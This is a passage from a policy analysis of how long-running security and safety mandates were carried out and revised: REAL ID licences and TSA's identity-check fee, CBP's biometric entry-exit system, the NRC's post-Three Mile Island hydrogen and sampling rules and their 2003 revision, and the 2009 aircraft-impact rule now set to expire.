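Minnesota's experience suggests pressure from DHS eventually worked. Burress (2025), in *REAL ID Act Implementation in Minnesota*, reports that the state banned even planning for the new cards in 2009. In 2015 DHS refused to grant another extension, saying the state had not justified its continued failure to comply. The legislature allowed planning the next year and full compliance in 2017, and the first cards appeared in October 2018.

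Minnesota's legislators also tried to limit their commitment. Their 2017 law bars the state from carrying out later changes to the federal requirements. If the federal government adds to or changes the official purposes for which people need the card, the state must stop issuing it.

### Enforcement, and then a fee

In January 2024, 16 years after the original deadline, only about 56 percent of licences and identity cards in circulation met the standard, according to DHS (2024). In 22 states the share was below 40 percent. The department worried about the effect on airports of starting enforcement all at once, but DHS (2025) argued in its final rule that a phased start would be more effective "than further extensions of the enforcement deadline". Enforcement at airports began on 7 May 2025, and by December every state and territory complied.

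A state complies when it issues cards that meet the standard, even if many residents keep their old ones. Those residents could still fly with a passport or another accepted document, or after a separate identity check that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) described as slow and labour-intensive. In November 2025 the agency proposed charging $18 for a new version of this check, as CBS News reported. Less than two weeks later TSA (2025) announced a fee of $45, which covers ten days of travel. The service, TSA Confirm.ID, opened on 1 February 2026. TSA said that travellers without the right documents, rather than taxpayers, should pay for the service (Miami International Airport, *TSA fee option for travelers without REAL ID begins February 1*, 2026).

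The fee changes what the mandate requires in practice. Biometric Update reports that a traveller without a compliant card can now pay to have officials establish their identity by other means, including biometrics. This is close to a performance standard, because the agency's aim is to know who is boarding and the card is only one way to show it. If the check is unreliable, the agency is selling a way around its own security rule, but if it is reliable, it is unclear why everyone else needs a particular card.

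Before the fee began, TSA said that 94 percent of travellers already showed acceptable identification, according to Secret Los Angeles. That figure includes passports and covers only people who fly, so it does not mean that the share of compliant cards had risen from 56 to 94 percent. Demand for the cards continued after enforcement began. New Jersey issued 750,000 in roughly the first ten months of 2026 and cut the average wait for an appointment from 73 days to three, according to a state announcement reported in Newsroom America's *REAL ID Wait Times in New Jersey Fall* (2026). The fee was still $45 in mid-November, according to Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026).

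### Recording who leaves

Congress first ordered an automated entry-exit system in a 1996 immigration law, five years before the attacks, so that officials could match departures to arrivals and find people who had overstayed. It passed two more laws on the subject in 2000. After the attacks it legislated again in 2001, 2002 and 2004, in the 2007 Act that also required container scanning, and in a trade law passed in the 2015–16 session. The later laws added biometrics and gave terrorism as a reason.

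Biometric checks were easier to introduce for arrivals than for departures. Every arriving visitor already has to stop in front of an officer, and DHS began taking biometrics from some of them in 2004. American airports have no equivalent stop for departing passengers. People on international flights walk through the same halls as everyone else and board at ordinary gates, so there was no obvious place to put an officer with a fingerprint reader.

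The department tried several ways around this. From 2004 to 2007 it placed self-service fingerprint kiosks at a number of airports and seaports, but many departing visitors did not use them. In 2009 it tested fingerprinting by officers at a departure gate in Detroit and a security checkpoint in Atlanta. Neither test led to a national system. In *Implementation of an Entry-Exit System*, Kephart (2013), formerly the 9/11 Commission's counsel on borders, told a House committee that the effort had by then lasted 17 years. According to an official account quoted in the Center for Immigration Studies' *Biometric Exit Tracking*, the department was still gathering information in 2012 on the costs and benefits of its options at airports.

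### From fingerprints to faces

Facial recognition solved much of the practical problem because it needs only a camera at the gate. *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the final rule from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), describes the process. Before a flight, CBP uses the passenger list to gather photographs that the travellers have already given the government for passports, visas or earlier crossings. Software then compares the camera's picture with this small gallery, which is much faster than searching every photograph the government holds. If the software finds a match, the system records the departure; otherwise, someone checks the passenger's documents by hand.

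CBP cites federal tests in which the technology matched more than 98 percent of travellers. On a flight of 200, that could leave up to four people for airline staff to check, which they can manage. The agency still takes fingerprints when it first encounters a visitor.

CBP's regulations restricted exit checks to pilot programs at a limited number of ports until the rule took effect on 26 December 2025. The agency may now photograph every noncitizen entering or leaving the country. The rule also ends the exemptions from photographs for children under 14 and people over 79. Visitors who refuse can be found inadmissible or in breach of their status. US citizens may decline, and the agency says it deletes their photographs within 12 hours of confirming who they are.

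The system is still unfinished. CBP expects to cover entry and exit at all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years of the rule, so 2028 at the earliest. It has not settled on a method for people who leave by land, whether on foot or by car, and gives no date for either. A visitor who flies in and drives out to Canada can therefore leave without a biometric record of the departure.

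### Old purposes and new ones

The official documents show a change in emphasis, but fewer completely new purposes than one might expect.

| Document | Purposes it gives |
|---|---|
| Entry-exit law, 1996 | Finding people who overstay |
| 9/11 Commission, 2004 | Stopping terrorists; also links to immigration records and faster travel for known visitors |
| House bill on licences, 2005 | Secure licences, keeping terrorists from abusing asylum, easier removal on terrorism grounds, a border fence at San Diego |
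| CBP rule, 2025 | Terrorism, document fraud, overstays, unlawful entry, child trafficking, shorter queues |
| TSA on licences, 2025 | "Security and efficiency" at checkpoints |

Immigration control was part of the licence law from the start. The long title of the House bill, *Real ID Act* (2005), covers asylum and the border fence as well as licences, and the Act itself makes lawful status a condition of getting a card. In the Heritage Foundation's *Making REAL ID a Reality*, a supporter said one aim was to stop people from using a licence to conceal an expired visa. Biometric exit checks were originally meant for immigration control, with counterterrorism added later. The 2025 rule cites both purposes but contains much more detail on immigration, including an estimate that about 854,000 people who arrived by air or sea overstayed in fiscal year 2022.

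Convenience has become a more prominent reason for these checks. In 2004 the commission wanted a fast lane so that inspectors could concentrate on risky travellers. By 2025 CBP was presenting shorter waits and easier connections as benefits for passengers and airlines generally. TSA has made a similar shift for domestic flights. *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (ABC News, 2026) covered automatic gates at three airports in June, and *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) reported a wider rollout in September.

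The clearest case of drift is the end of the age exemptions. CBP explains that these dated from a time when fingerprints were hard to take from the very young and very old, and officials used them mainly to look for criminal records. It now says "the use of biometrics has expanded beyond criminal history background checks". A child's photograph will let officials link that person's childhood and adult immigration records. This purpose differs from recognising a terrorist with a false passport, but the agency relies on the same statutes for both.

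### Did waiting make the rules better?

Supporters can say that the mandates simply took a long time to carry out. Jacobs (2025), in *DHS Issues Rule to Expand Biometric Data Collection at Ports of Entry*, welcomes the biometric rule as the implementation of "decades-old laws". This argument is fairly convincing for departures, because by missing early deadlines DHS probably spared airports the expense of rebuilding terminals around fingerprint stations and then replacing the stations once cameras could do the job.

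Better technology does little to explain why secure driving licences took 20 years, since the cards that states issue today are much like those Congress described in 2005. States objected to the cost and the loss of control, and DHS repeatedly gave them more time. Some delay was useful, since the more flexible rules of 2008 came with a much lower federal cost estimate. But the extensions also gave drivers little reason to replace a valid licence, and more than two-fifths of cards still did not meet the requirements 16 months before enforcement.

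Critics can reply that nobody has shown that either mandate makes an attack less likely. Stricter checks might have exposed the false affidavits in Virginia. But most of the hijackers had not overstayed, and under the REAL ID Act a visitor with a valid visa and genuine proof of address can get a temporary card. CBP estimates that the biometric system will have a net cost of $587 million to $722 million from 2017 to 2029, depending on how it discounts future years. It calls security the main benefit but could not put a figure on it, and the savings it could estimate in dollars come from faster processing of arrivals. Officials also produced the overstay estimate from ordinary travel records, without a complete biometric exit system. The exit pilots did identify hundreds of people who had entered unlawfully, though those people were already leaving.

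Congress legislated on entry and exit eight times, and CBP published its proposal in 2020, received 320 comments and adopted it without substantive change. The complaint that the rules were put to new uses without a fresh decision is therefore only partly right, but no one had to justify the whole programme again. The commission had proposed such a test for security powers, and some provisions of the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law passed after the attacks, had a sunset clause that forced Congress to reconsider them in 2005. The licence and biometric mandates had no expiry date, so DHS could continue with both without showing that they met the commission's test.

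## Reactor safety rules after Three Mile Island (1979)

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, required them to install a great deal of equipment. It then spent about two decades studying how such accidents develop, and withdrew requirements that its research showed did little for safety. The licence and biometric mandates never had this kind of review. But the presidential commission that investigated the accident had thought from the start that equipment was not the main problem.

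### What happened on 28 March 1979

Three Mile Island is a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. In its Unit 2 reactor, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water boiled to drive the turbine. At about four in the morning the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped, and the accident developed in five steps:

1. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel went on producing heat through radioactive decay.
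2. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought that it had closed.
3. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. One instrument suggested that the system was too full, which the operators' training had taught them to avoid, so they cut the flow.
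4. The upper part of the core boiled dry and overheated. Zirconium in the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, reacted with steam and gave off hydrogen. About half the core melted.
5. Hydrogen escaped into the containment, the strong building around the reactor, and burned there almost ten hours after the accident began. The pressure jumped, but the building held.

The accident destroyed the reactor but released little radioactivity. Officials outside the plant struggled to find out how dangerous the accident was. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area.

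### The Kemeny Commission's diagnosis

President Jimmy Carter appointed twelve people to investigate the accident. John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired the group. Congress gave them subpoena power, and they reported in October 1979, about six months after they started.

The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for President Carter, concluded that the basic problems lay with people and organisations, and that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human mistakes. It faulted organisations as well as the operators, who had poor training, confusing procedures and a control room in which more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. A relief valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island, as one had in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators caught it in time. After the Davis-Besse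 incident, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

The Kemeny Commission blamed both the NRC and the industry. In its view, both had come to believe that plants were safe enough and had concentrated on large failures, such as the rupture of a main pipe, rather than smaller, more likely ones. It also warned that a large volume of detailed regulations could harm safety if companies came to treat compliance as the goal.

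The Kemeny Commission's 44 recommendations were only partly adopted. The boldest was to replace the five-member leadership of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator whom the president could remove. President Carter rejected this but gave the NRC's chairman more authority in a 1980 reorganisation. He accepted the recommendation to put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of emergency planning outside the plants, and in 1980 the NRC made adequate emergency plans a condition of operating a reactor. The Kemeny commissioners could not agree on whether to stop new construction permits while the reforms took place.

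The Kemeny Commission also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Electricity companies had begun planning a body to do this before the commission's report appeared, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to examine each plant about every two years. It does not publish its grades, but chief executives see them and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

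INPO probably came closest to acting on the commission's main finding. American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the following decades, although it is hard to separate INPO's effect from stricter regulation and the companies' own interest in keeping reactors running. Peer review also has limits. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had provided the unheeded warning, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

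### The regulator's list

The NRC's main response was a list. It published *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* in November 1980, a document better known by its report number, NUREG-0737. Some items dealt with people. Each shift had to include a technical adviser with engineering training, for example, and companies had to improve their emergency procedures. But much of the list consisted of things to install:

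- a direct signal of whether a relief valve was open or closed
- instruments to warn operators that the core was short of cooling water
- vents at the high points of the reactor's cooling system, to release trapped gas
- equipment for taking samples of radioactive water and air after an accident
- shielding where staff would have to work during an accident
- automatic starting of the backup water supply to the steam generators

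Most of these were sensible answers to something that had gone wrong. The valve signal dealt directly with the operators' worst misunderstanding. Still, the emphasis differed from Kemeny's, because the NRC could order a company to fit a valve indicator by a certain date and send an inspector to look at it, but had no comparable way to order a better attitude to safety.

### Five percent and forty-five percent

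One of the NRC's most instructive post-accident rules concerned hydrogen. It revised section 50.44 of the NRC's regulations, adopted in October 1978, five months before the accident. The original version required a company to show that hydrogen would not burn uncontrollably in the containment after a loss of cooling water, or that the plant could survive if it did. Otherwise the company had to fill the containment with a gas that does not support burning.

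To apply this test, companies needed to know how much hydrogen to expect. It comes from a simple reaction:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

Each kilogram of zirconium that reacts gives off about 44 grams of hydrogen, so the amount of gas depends directly on how much cladding oxidises. The NRC told companies to assume that 5 percent of the cladding would oxidise. The NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003) explains that the agency took the release expected in a design-basis accident, the standard accident a plant must be able to withstand, and multiplied it by five as a precaution. At Three Mile Island about 45 percent of the cladding oxidised, nine times the assumed amount.

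The containment building at Three Mile Island survived because it was large and strong. Other plants had smaller or weaker containments, so the NRC reassessed each type and amended the rule in 1981 and 1985.

| Type of containment | Danger from hydrogen | Requirement after the accident | Since 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I and II boiling water reactors | Small space and a lot of zirconium, so a burn would probably break the containment | Nitrogen atmosphere (1981) | Kept |
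| Mark III boiling water reactors, and pressurised reactors that use ice to condense steam | A severe threat without special equipment | System able to handle hydrogen from 75 percent of the cladding (1985) | Kept |
| Large, strong containments like the one at Three Mile Island | Likely to survive a burn | No nitrogen or igniters | No change |
| Any of these, if the plant relied mainly on venting or added air to control hydrogen | Slow build-up after an accident | Recombiners (1981) | Dropped |

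Filling a containment with nitrogen is called inerting. The hydrogen is still there, but it cannot burn with less than 4 percent oxygen in the atmosphere. The plants in the second row use igniters, electrical devices that burn the hydrogen in small amounts before enough collects to damage the building.

A recombiner joins hydrogen to oxygen in a controlled way, usually by heating the gas, and produces water vapour. The recombiners that American plants installed were slow. A typical unit handled about 100 cubic feet of gas a minute, and a large containment holds about two million cubic feet, so passing all of it through the unit once would take about two weeks. This was fast enough for radiolysis, in which radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen over days and weeks, but at Three Mile Island the hydrogen formed and burned within ten hours.

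When the NRC wrote the 1981 amendment, it had good evidence for inerting small containments, because the accident at Three Mile Island had just produced far more hydrogen than anyone had planned for. It had much less reason to think that recombiners would help with such a large, fast release. They had a narrower use, since a plant without one might have had to vent hydrogen from the containment, releasing radioactive gas as well.

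### Twenty years of research and a revision

The NRC acknowledged in 1985 that it needed to know more about severe accidents. Over the next decade and a half it sponsored research on how cores melt and how hydrogen forms, spreads and burns. It used the results in probabilistic risk assessments, in which engineers list the chains of failures that could damage a core, then estimate how likely each one is and how much radioactivity it would release.

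In 2000 the agency's staff used these assessments to examine the hydrogen rule line by line. They found that the smaller hydrogen release assumed in the original rule did not add to the chance of a large escape of radioactivity in about the first 24 hours after core damage began. After that, the strain on the containment would be no worse, and there would be time to act. The danger came from severe accidents that produced much more hydrogen, in which inerting and igniters mattered a great deal. The research supported the agency's judgement in 1981 and 1985 about which containments were vulnerable, but not the requirement for recombiners.

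The revised rule took effect in October 2003. The NRC dropped the 5 percent release and the requirements for recombiners and backup hydrogen purge systems. It kept the requirements for nitrogen in the small containments and the 75 percent standard for the intermediate ones. Every plant still had to be able to mix the air in its containment so that hydrogen could not collect in one place. For most new water-cooled reactors, the NRC kept a stricter requirement that the design handle the hydrogen from all the cladding around the fuel, either by inerting the containment or by keeping hydrogen below 10 percent of its atmosphere.

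The NRC also kept the requirement for hydrogen monitors, but moved it from a design standard towards a performance standard. Companies had previously committed to "safety-grade" instruments, which meet detailed requirements for manufacture and testing. They could now use commercial ones if these were reliable and worked continuously in the conditions of a severe accident. One manufacturer objected that radiation and airborne particles could disable commercial monitors in the worst accidents. The NRC replied that companies would have to take those conditions into account, and that some commercial models could measure a wider range of hydrogen concentrations than the existing ones. It also argued that less reliable monitors would not endanger the public, because operators could start the igniters without them.

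A private engineer, Bob Christie, had petitioned for many of these changes in 1999. The NRC did not grant his requests to remove hydrogen monitoring and the mixing requirement, or to let companies design new reactors for 75 percent oxidation instead of 100.

Most of the other people who took part worked in the industry. When the NRC posted draft wording in 2001, the seven commenters were Christie, the industry's trade association, four utilities and a law firm that represented an industry group, according to the NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2002). The formal proposal drew 14 letters, including one from a citizens' group, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, and two from private citizens. The group said the changes served only the companies' financial interests and relied on too little data from Three Mile Island. In reply to such doubts, the NRC (2003) cited 20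 years of research, and it made no significant changes to its proposal.

The data objection was weaker than it sounds, because the NRC had drawn on many other experiments and plant studies. But the group was right that saving money was one of the aims. The NRC described the revision as a way to reduce the burden on companies, and it justified dropping recombiners in the small containments partly on the grounds that maintaining them cost more than they were worth.

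### Samples that nobody needed quickly

The NRC had already begun to remove another requirement on the 1980 list, the post-accident sampling system. Staff could use this system to collect and analyse highly radioactive water and air safely and promptly. The NRC had required it because drawing a sample of reactor water at Three Mile Island had exposed workers to excessive radiation.

In 1998 and 1999 two groups of plant owners argued that the results would not help anyone manage an accident. The NRC agreed, and its *Notice of Availability for Referencing in License Amendment Applications* (2000) lists 15 measurements that plants no longer had to be equipped to take, including the acidity of the reactor water and the oxygen in the containment. The staff found that emergency managers either could get the same information from other instruments or did not need it in the early stages of an accident.

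Samples could still help with the long clean-up and with the public's questions about what had escaped, so companies had to keep contingency plans for taking them, but did not have to practise the plans in drills. Companies also had to be able to recognise fuel damage by other means and measure radioactive iodine outside the plant. The NRC wrote one model safety evaluation that many plants could cite, so companies did not each have to argue the case from the beginning. Of the nine comments on this arrangement, one came from a member of the public and the rest from companies, their trade association or a law firm representing them.

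### Did Fukushima prove the revision wrong?

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions tore apart three reactor buildings. In *U.S. Dropped Nuclear Rule Meant to Avert Hydrogen Explosions*, The New York Times quoted Paul Blanch, a nuclear safety critic who had helped install recombiners at a Connecticut plant. Blanch said the NRC had "gutted the rule" because the industry wanted to save money. The NRC answered that American containments were strong enough without recombiners or that plants had other ways to deal with hydrogen.

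The Fukushima explosions are poor evidence for bringing recombiners back. The reactors had Mark I containments filled with nitrogen, a safeguard that the NRC had kept. Hydrogen leaked from the containments into the surrounding buildings, which held ordinary air, and exploded. Recombiners that drew gas from the containments would have had far too little capacity for that much hydrogen, and the usual electrically heated kind would have had no power.

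But the accident exposed a weakness in another part of the revision. The 2000 study found that the intermediate containments were safe from hydrogen if their igniters worked, and the igniters need electricity. In a footnote to the 2003 rule, the NRC said that companies did not have to keep the igniters working during a station blackout, when a plant loses its normal and backup supplies of alternating current. It was studying that problem separately. The NRC also relied on the industry's voluntary guidelines for venting hydrogen in the later stages of an accident, and accepted that operators could not vent these containments without power.

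After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and required reactors with Mark I and II containments to have vents that would work in a severe accident. It did not restore the requirement for recombiners, which were the wrong remedy for the real danger Blanch had identified.

### Why the NRC could change its mind

The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC a general power to make, amend and rescind rules. Congress had not written the hydrogen percentages, recombiners or sampling systems into a statute, so the NRC could revise its hydrogen rule without going back to Congress. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, can only keep postponing the container-scanning deadline.

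The agency also had evidence, because it had kept funding accident research long after the policy window closed. A regulator without that budget might have had to choose between keeping the recombiners indefinitely and taking the industry's word that they were useless. Risk assessment helped by giving the staff a common way to compare the items. Without it, any proposal to remove one could have looked like a proposal to make reactors less safe.

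The backfit rule made some safety changes harder to require than others. A backfit is a new requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved. Before imposing one, the NRC must normally show that it would substantially increase public protection and that this benefit justifies the cost. The most important exception is for changes a plant needs to provide adequate protection at all. The agency adopted the modern form of the rule in the 1980s, after companies complained about the stream of new requirements that followed Three Mile Island.

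The NRC did not need such an analysis in 2003, because it does not count an optional relaxation as a backfit. A company could keep its recombiners or remove them, and its existing hydrogen controls still counted as compliance. But improving the igniters' power supply would have imposed a new requirement on existing plants, and the NRC left that question to a separate cost-benefit study while the relaxations went ahead. The backfit rule protects companies from expensive requirements that achieve little, but it also makes old rules easier to loosen than to tighten.

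### The revision that began in 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had nine months to publish proposals and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the order also made it government policy to quadruple the country's reactor fleet by 2050.

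The agency took longer than that to publish some of its main proposals. In July 2026 it released a 553-page proposal with 17 sets of changes to reactor licensing, siting and oversight. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, counted eight proposed rules with comment periods in July and August. Another broad proposal, published in September, would apply to both existing and new plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). Several of the changes affect requirements or recommendations that came out of the 1979 accident.

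| Subject | Connection with Three Mile Island | Planned change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | Confusion over evacuation, then the NRC's 1980 rule | A more flexible framework, open to all reactors, with planning zones that vary with the risk | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Reporting of plant events | NRC notification rule of 1980 | Fewer reports of events that are not emergencies | Proposed, September 2026 |
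| Control-room staffing | Item on the 1980 list, then a 1983 rule | More flexibility for companies | Proposed, September 2026 |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts | The Kemeny Commission wanted it to have a stronger role | Mandatory reviews only where a statute requires them | Direct final rule, open for comment until 17 December 2026 |

A direct final rule takes effect without a separate proposal unless the agency receives significant objections. The investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, expects this one to remove a bottleneck for 85 licence renewals. The NRC cannot abolish the reviews that Congress requires, a limit that did not apply to the hydrogen revision.

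The executive summary of the NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, does not list hydrogen control among the major changes. But the proposal would let companies suggest performance-based criteria to replace existing prescriptive ones, which might include some of the hydrogen percentages. The NRC would also revise section 50.34, which covers what a licence application must contain and includes the Three Mile Island requirements for newer reactors, although the summary mentions only changes to other technical information.

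The NRC has finalised much less than it has proposed. In October it completed a rule that lets companies use test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have authorised. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order. Applicants must still show that their own plant meets NRC requirements, so the rule does not remove any of the equipment ordered after 1979. The wider programme also includes an expiry date for the 2009 rule on aircraft impacts. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for the commissioners to make a final decision on the July proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

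### For and against the new revision

Supporters say that many rules have fallen behind the technology. The NRC based its fixed limits on the large reactors and knowledge of earlier decades, and a small reactor with much less radioactive material may not need the same evacuation zone. Its builder now often has to request an exemption, a process Nieh calls inefficient and unpredictable. The NRC estimates that the July proposal would save the agency and the industry a total of $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year. The agency says it would still require reasonable assurance that officials can protect people in an emergency.

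Critics worry about speed and independence. When Trump signed the order, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that weakening the regulator's independence would make a serious accident more likely. The plan to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" has been especially controversial, but that standard is older than Three Mile Island. According to ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, the NRC considers that the standard adds cost without measurable safety benefit, and Nieh expects little change at existing plants. It is also unclear how much the new rules will speed up construction. Martucci notes that only a handful of reactors are being built and experts expect few, if any, to open before 2030.

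Two of the proposed changes deserve particular care given what happened in 1979. The first would reduce reports of non-emergency events. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was the sort of minor event other plants needed to learn from. INPO now shares such information within the industry, which may make some official reports unnecessary, but its findings are largely confidential.

The other is a plan to use numerical thresholds to define more precisely which accidents a reactor must withstand, so that companies concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". In 1978 the NRC required plants to handle what it considered a cautious amount of hydrogen, and the first severe accident at an American commercial plant produced nine times as much. Risk assessment has improved greatly since then, and the agency still intends to require some protection against less likely accidents, but the result will depend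 on how well anyone can estimate the frequency of events that have rarely or never happened.

Such changes can require a lot of evidence. For the 2003 revision, the NRC examined one rule, had two decades of research to draw on, and took almost four years from Christie's first letter to the final text. The July proposal covers 17 subjects and allowed 45 days for comments. The agency describes it as the result of decades of experience and earlier reform efforts, which is true of some parts. It also says some of the changes "had not been advanced as regulatory priorities" before the executive order. Those changes may still be good, but the NRC probably proposed them when it did because of the order, not because of any new discovery about reactors.

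The five-member commission that Carter chose to keep still runs the NRC, but it is less independent of the president than it was in 1979. Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the agency's draft rules. Because the NRC can revise its own regulations, it could act on its research in 2003, and it can also act quickly on a president's instructions.

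## Designing reactors against aircraft impact (2009)

Section 50.150 of the NRC's regulations requires companies that want to build a new reactor to show that its design could withstand a crash by a large commercial aircraft. The NRC adopted this rule in 2009 without an end date. In April 2026, following an order from President Trump, it set the rule to expire on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it.

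### Eight years from the attacks to the rule

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 did not attack a nuclear plant, although the 9/11 Commission reported that their leader, Mohamed Atta, had considered attacking one near New York. The NRC first addressed plants that were already running, ordering them in February 2002 to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause, including an aircraft. Companies had to plan how staff would keep the fuel cool after losing a large part of the plant.

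In March 2007 the NRC left aircraft attacks out of the "design basis threat", the standard attack that a plant's security force must be able to defeat. The preamble to the NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) gives two reasons. Private guards cannot fight off an airliner with the weapons the law allows them, and the NRC does not expect plant operators to defend against attacks by enemies of the United States.

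In 2006 the NRC's staff proposed a broad security assessment for new reactor designs. The commissioners rejected it in April 2007 and asked for a narrower rule on aircraft impact, so that designers would include practical measures early. The proposed rule, which the NRC published for comment that October, told designers to avoid or limit the damage only "to the extent practicable". A year later, Borchardt and Cyr (2008), two senior NRC officials, asked the commissioners to approve a final rule, and an NRC draft of that rule still contained nearly the same phrase. The commissioners replaced it with a firm test, which they thought would be more stable and predictable.

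Dalton (2009) reports in *NRC Issues Final Rule On Aircraft Impact Assessment For New Units* that NRC chairman Dale Klein called the rule a "common sense approach" to an issue raised by the attacks. The rule took effect in July 2009.

### What an applicant must show

The applicant has to assess what a crash would do to its particular design and then include features that meet both parts of a test:

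- The reactor core stays cooled, or the containment stays intact.
- The used fuel stays cooled, or the pool that holds it stays intact.

The rule is mostly a performance standard, because the designer chooses the method. One designer might rely on a thick containment, while another might put two sets of cooling pumps on opposite sides of the plant so that one aircraft could not destroy both. But the NRC specifies the characteristics of the impact, and the applicant cannot rely on operators alone to prevent damage.

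The NRC also made the rule easier to meet in some ways. Applicants can use realistic calculations, and features they add only to meet this rule do not have to satisfy the stricter requirements for equipment that handles design-basis accidents. An application must describe the features and explain how they meet the test, but applicants do not have to submit the full assessment.

### Extra protection

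The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. The NRC decided that the 2002 order on fires and explosions was necessary for adequate protection, but that the aircraft rule was an additional safety enhancement. It reasoned that trained staff with a good plan could handle the consequences of a crash effectively, so a stronger design would add a margin to a plant that was already safe enough. It had taken a similar position in 1985, when it said that existing reactors posed no undue risk from severe accidents but that it expected new designs to do better.

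This classification made it much easier for the NRC to justify exempting reactors already in operation. If protection by design had been necessary for adequate safety, the NRC would have had great difficulty explaining why those reactors could do without it. The NRC also exempted plants that already had construction permits, because it thought the cost of changing a partly built reactor would be unjustified. But it applied the rule to new plants based on four designs it had certified earlier, because most commenters on the issue wanted every new plant to comply.

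The argument is coherent, but it requires much confidence in what staff could do after an airliner hit their plant, and the aircraft rule was meant to reduce reliance on them. The classification also made the rule easier to remove, because the NRC could later say that it had never been essential.

### What changed in designs, and at what cost

The rule's effect is clearest in the designs that companies had to amend. The NRC certified the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor in 1997 and later approved an amended version that met the aircraft rule. Westinghouse redesigned the shield building around its AP1000 reactor with steel plates on both sides of the concrete, partly to resist an aircraft impact. Two AP1000s opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. The cost of these changes is hard to separate from that of other revisions to the same designs.

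In 2009 the NRC estimated the aircraft impact rule's costs in dollars but not its benefits. It described the main benefit as an "improvement in knowledge" of how a new reactor would cope with an extreme event. The rule looked cheap partly because the NRC did not expect it to change much in the designs of the large reactors that companies were then proposing. Those reactors had strong containments that would give them considerable protection anyway, so most of the estimated cost was for carrying out and reviewing the assessments.

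The NRC now expects much higher costs. Many companies are developing small reactors or reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, and some of these may not need such a strong containment. Protecting them against aircraft impact could therefore require substantial design changes. In 2009 the NRC also thought it unlikely that anyone would apply for a new construction permit or operating licence in the next 20 years. It has since received several applications, and in the year to May 2026 it issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades (NRC, 2026).

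These changes affect the rule's benefits as well as its costs. A reactor without a strong containment has less built-in protection against an aircraft, so a rule that makes its designer consider an impact may be more useful. The NRC replies that such reactors are smaller targets and less likely to release much radioactivity. That may well be true of many of them, but a design-specific assessment could test it.

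### Executive Order 14270 and the Sunset Rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 14270, "Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy", in April 2025. It applies to the NRC, the Department of Energy, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025). The order directs the NRC to add a "conditional sunset date" to existing regulations issued under three nuclear statutes. Each regulation would expire a year later unless the agency extended it after asking the public about its costs and benefits.

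The order applies only as far as the law allows, and it exempts "regulatory permitting regimes authorized by statute". In *The Sunset Rule* (2025), published on 3 December, the NRC concluded that these exceptions covered the vast majority of its regulations. They covered the aircraft rule too, because it was part of the licensing system, but the NRC included it anyway, along with some other regulations that it considered unused or out of date. The NRC said that it "lacks any discretion" over whether to issue a sunset rule, but it chose to include the aircraft requirement.

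Most of the other items were minor, such as hearing procedures nobody had ever used, a site-review process that companies last used in the 1970s, and duplicate recordkeeping rules. The NRC expected no controversy, so it issued the package as a direct final rule and gave the public until 2 January 2026 to object.

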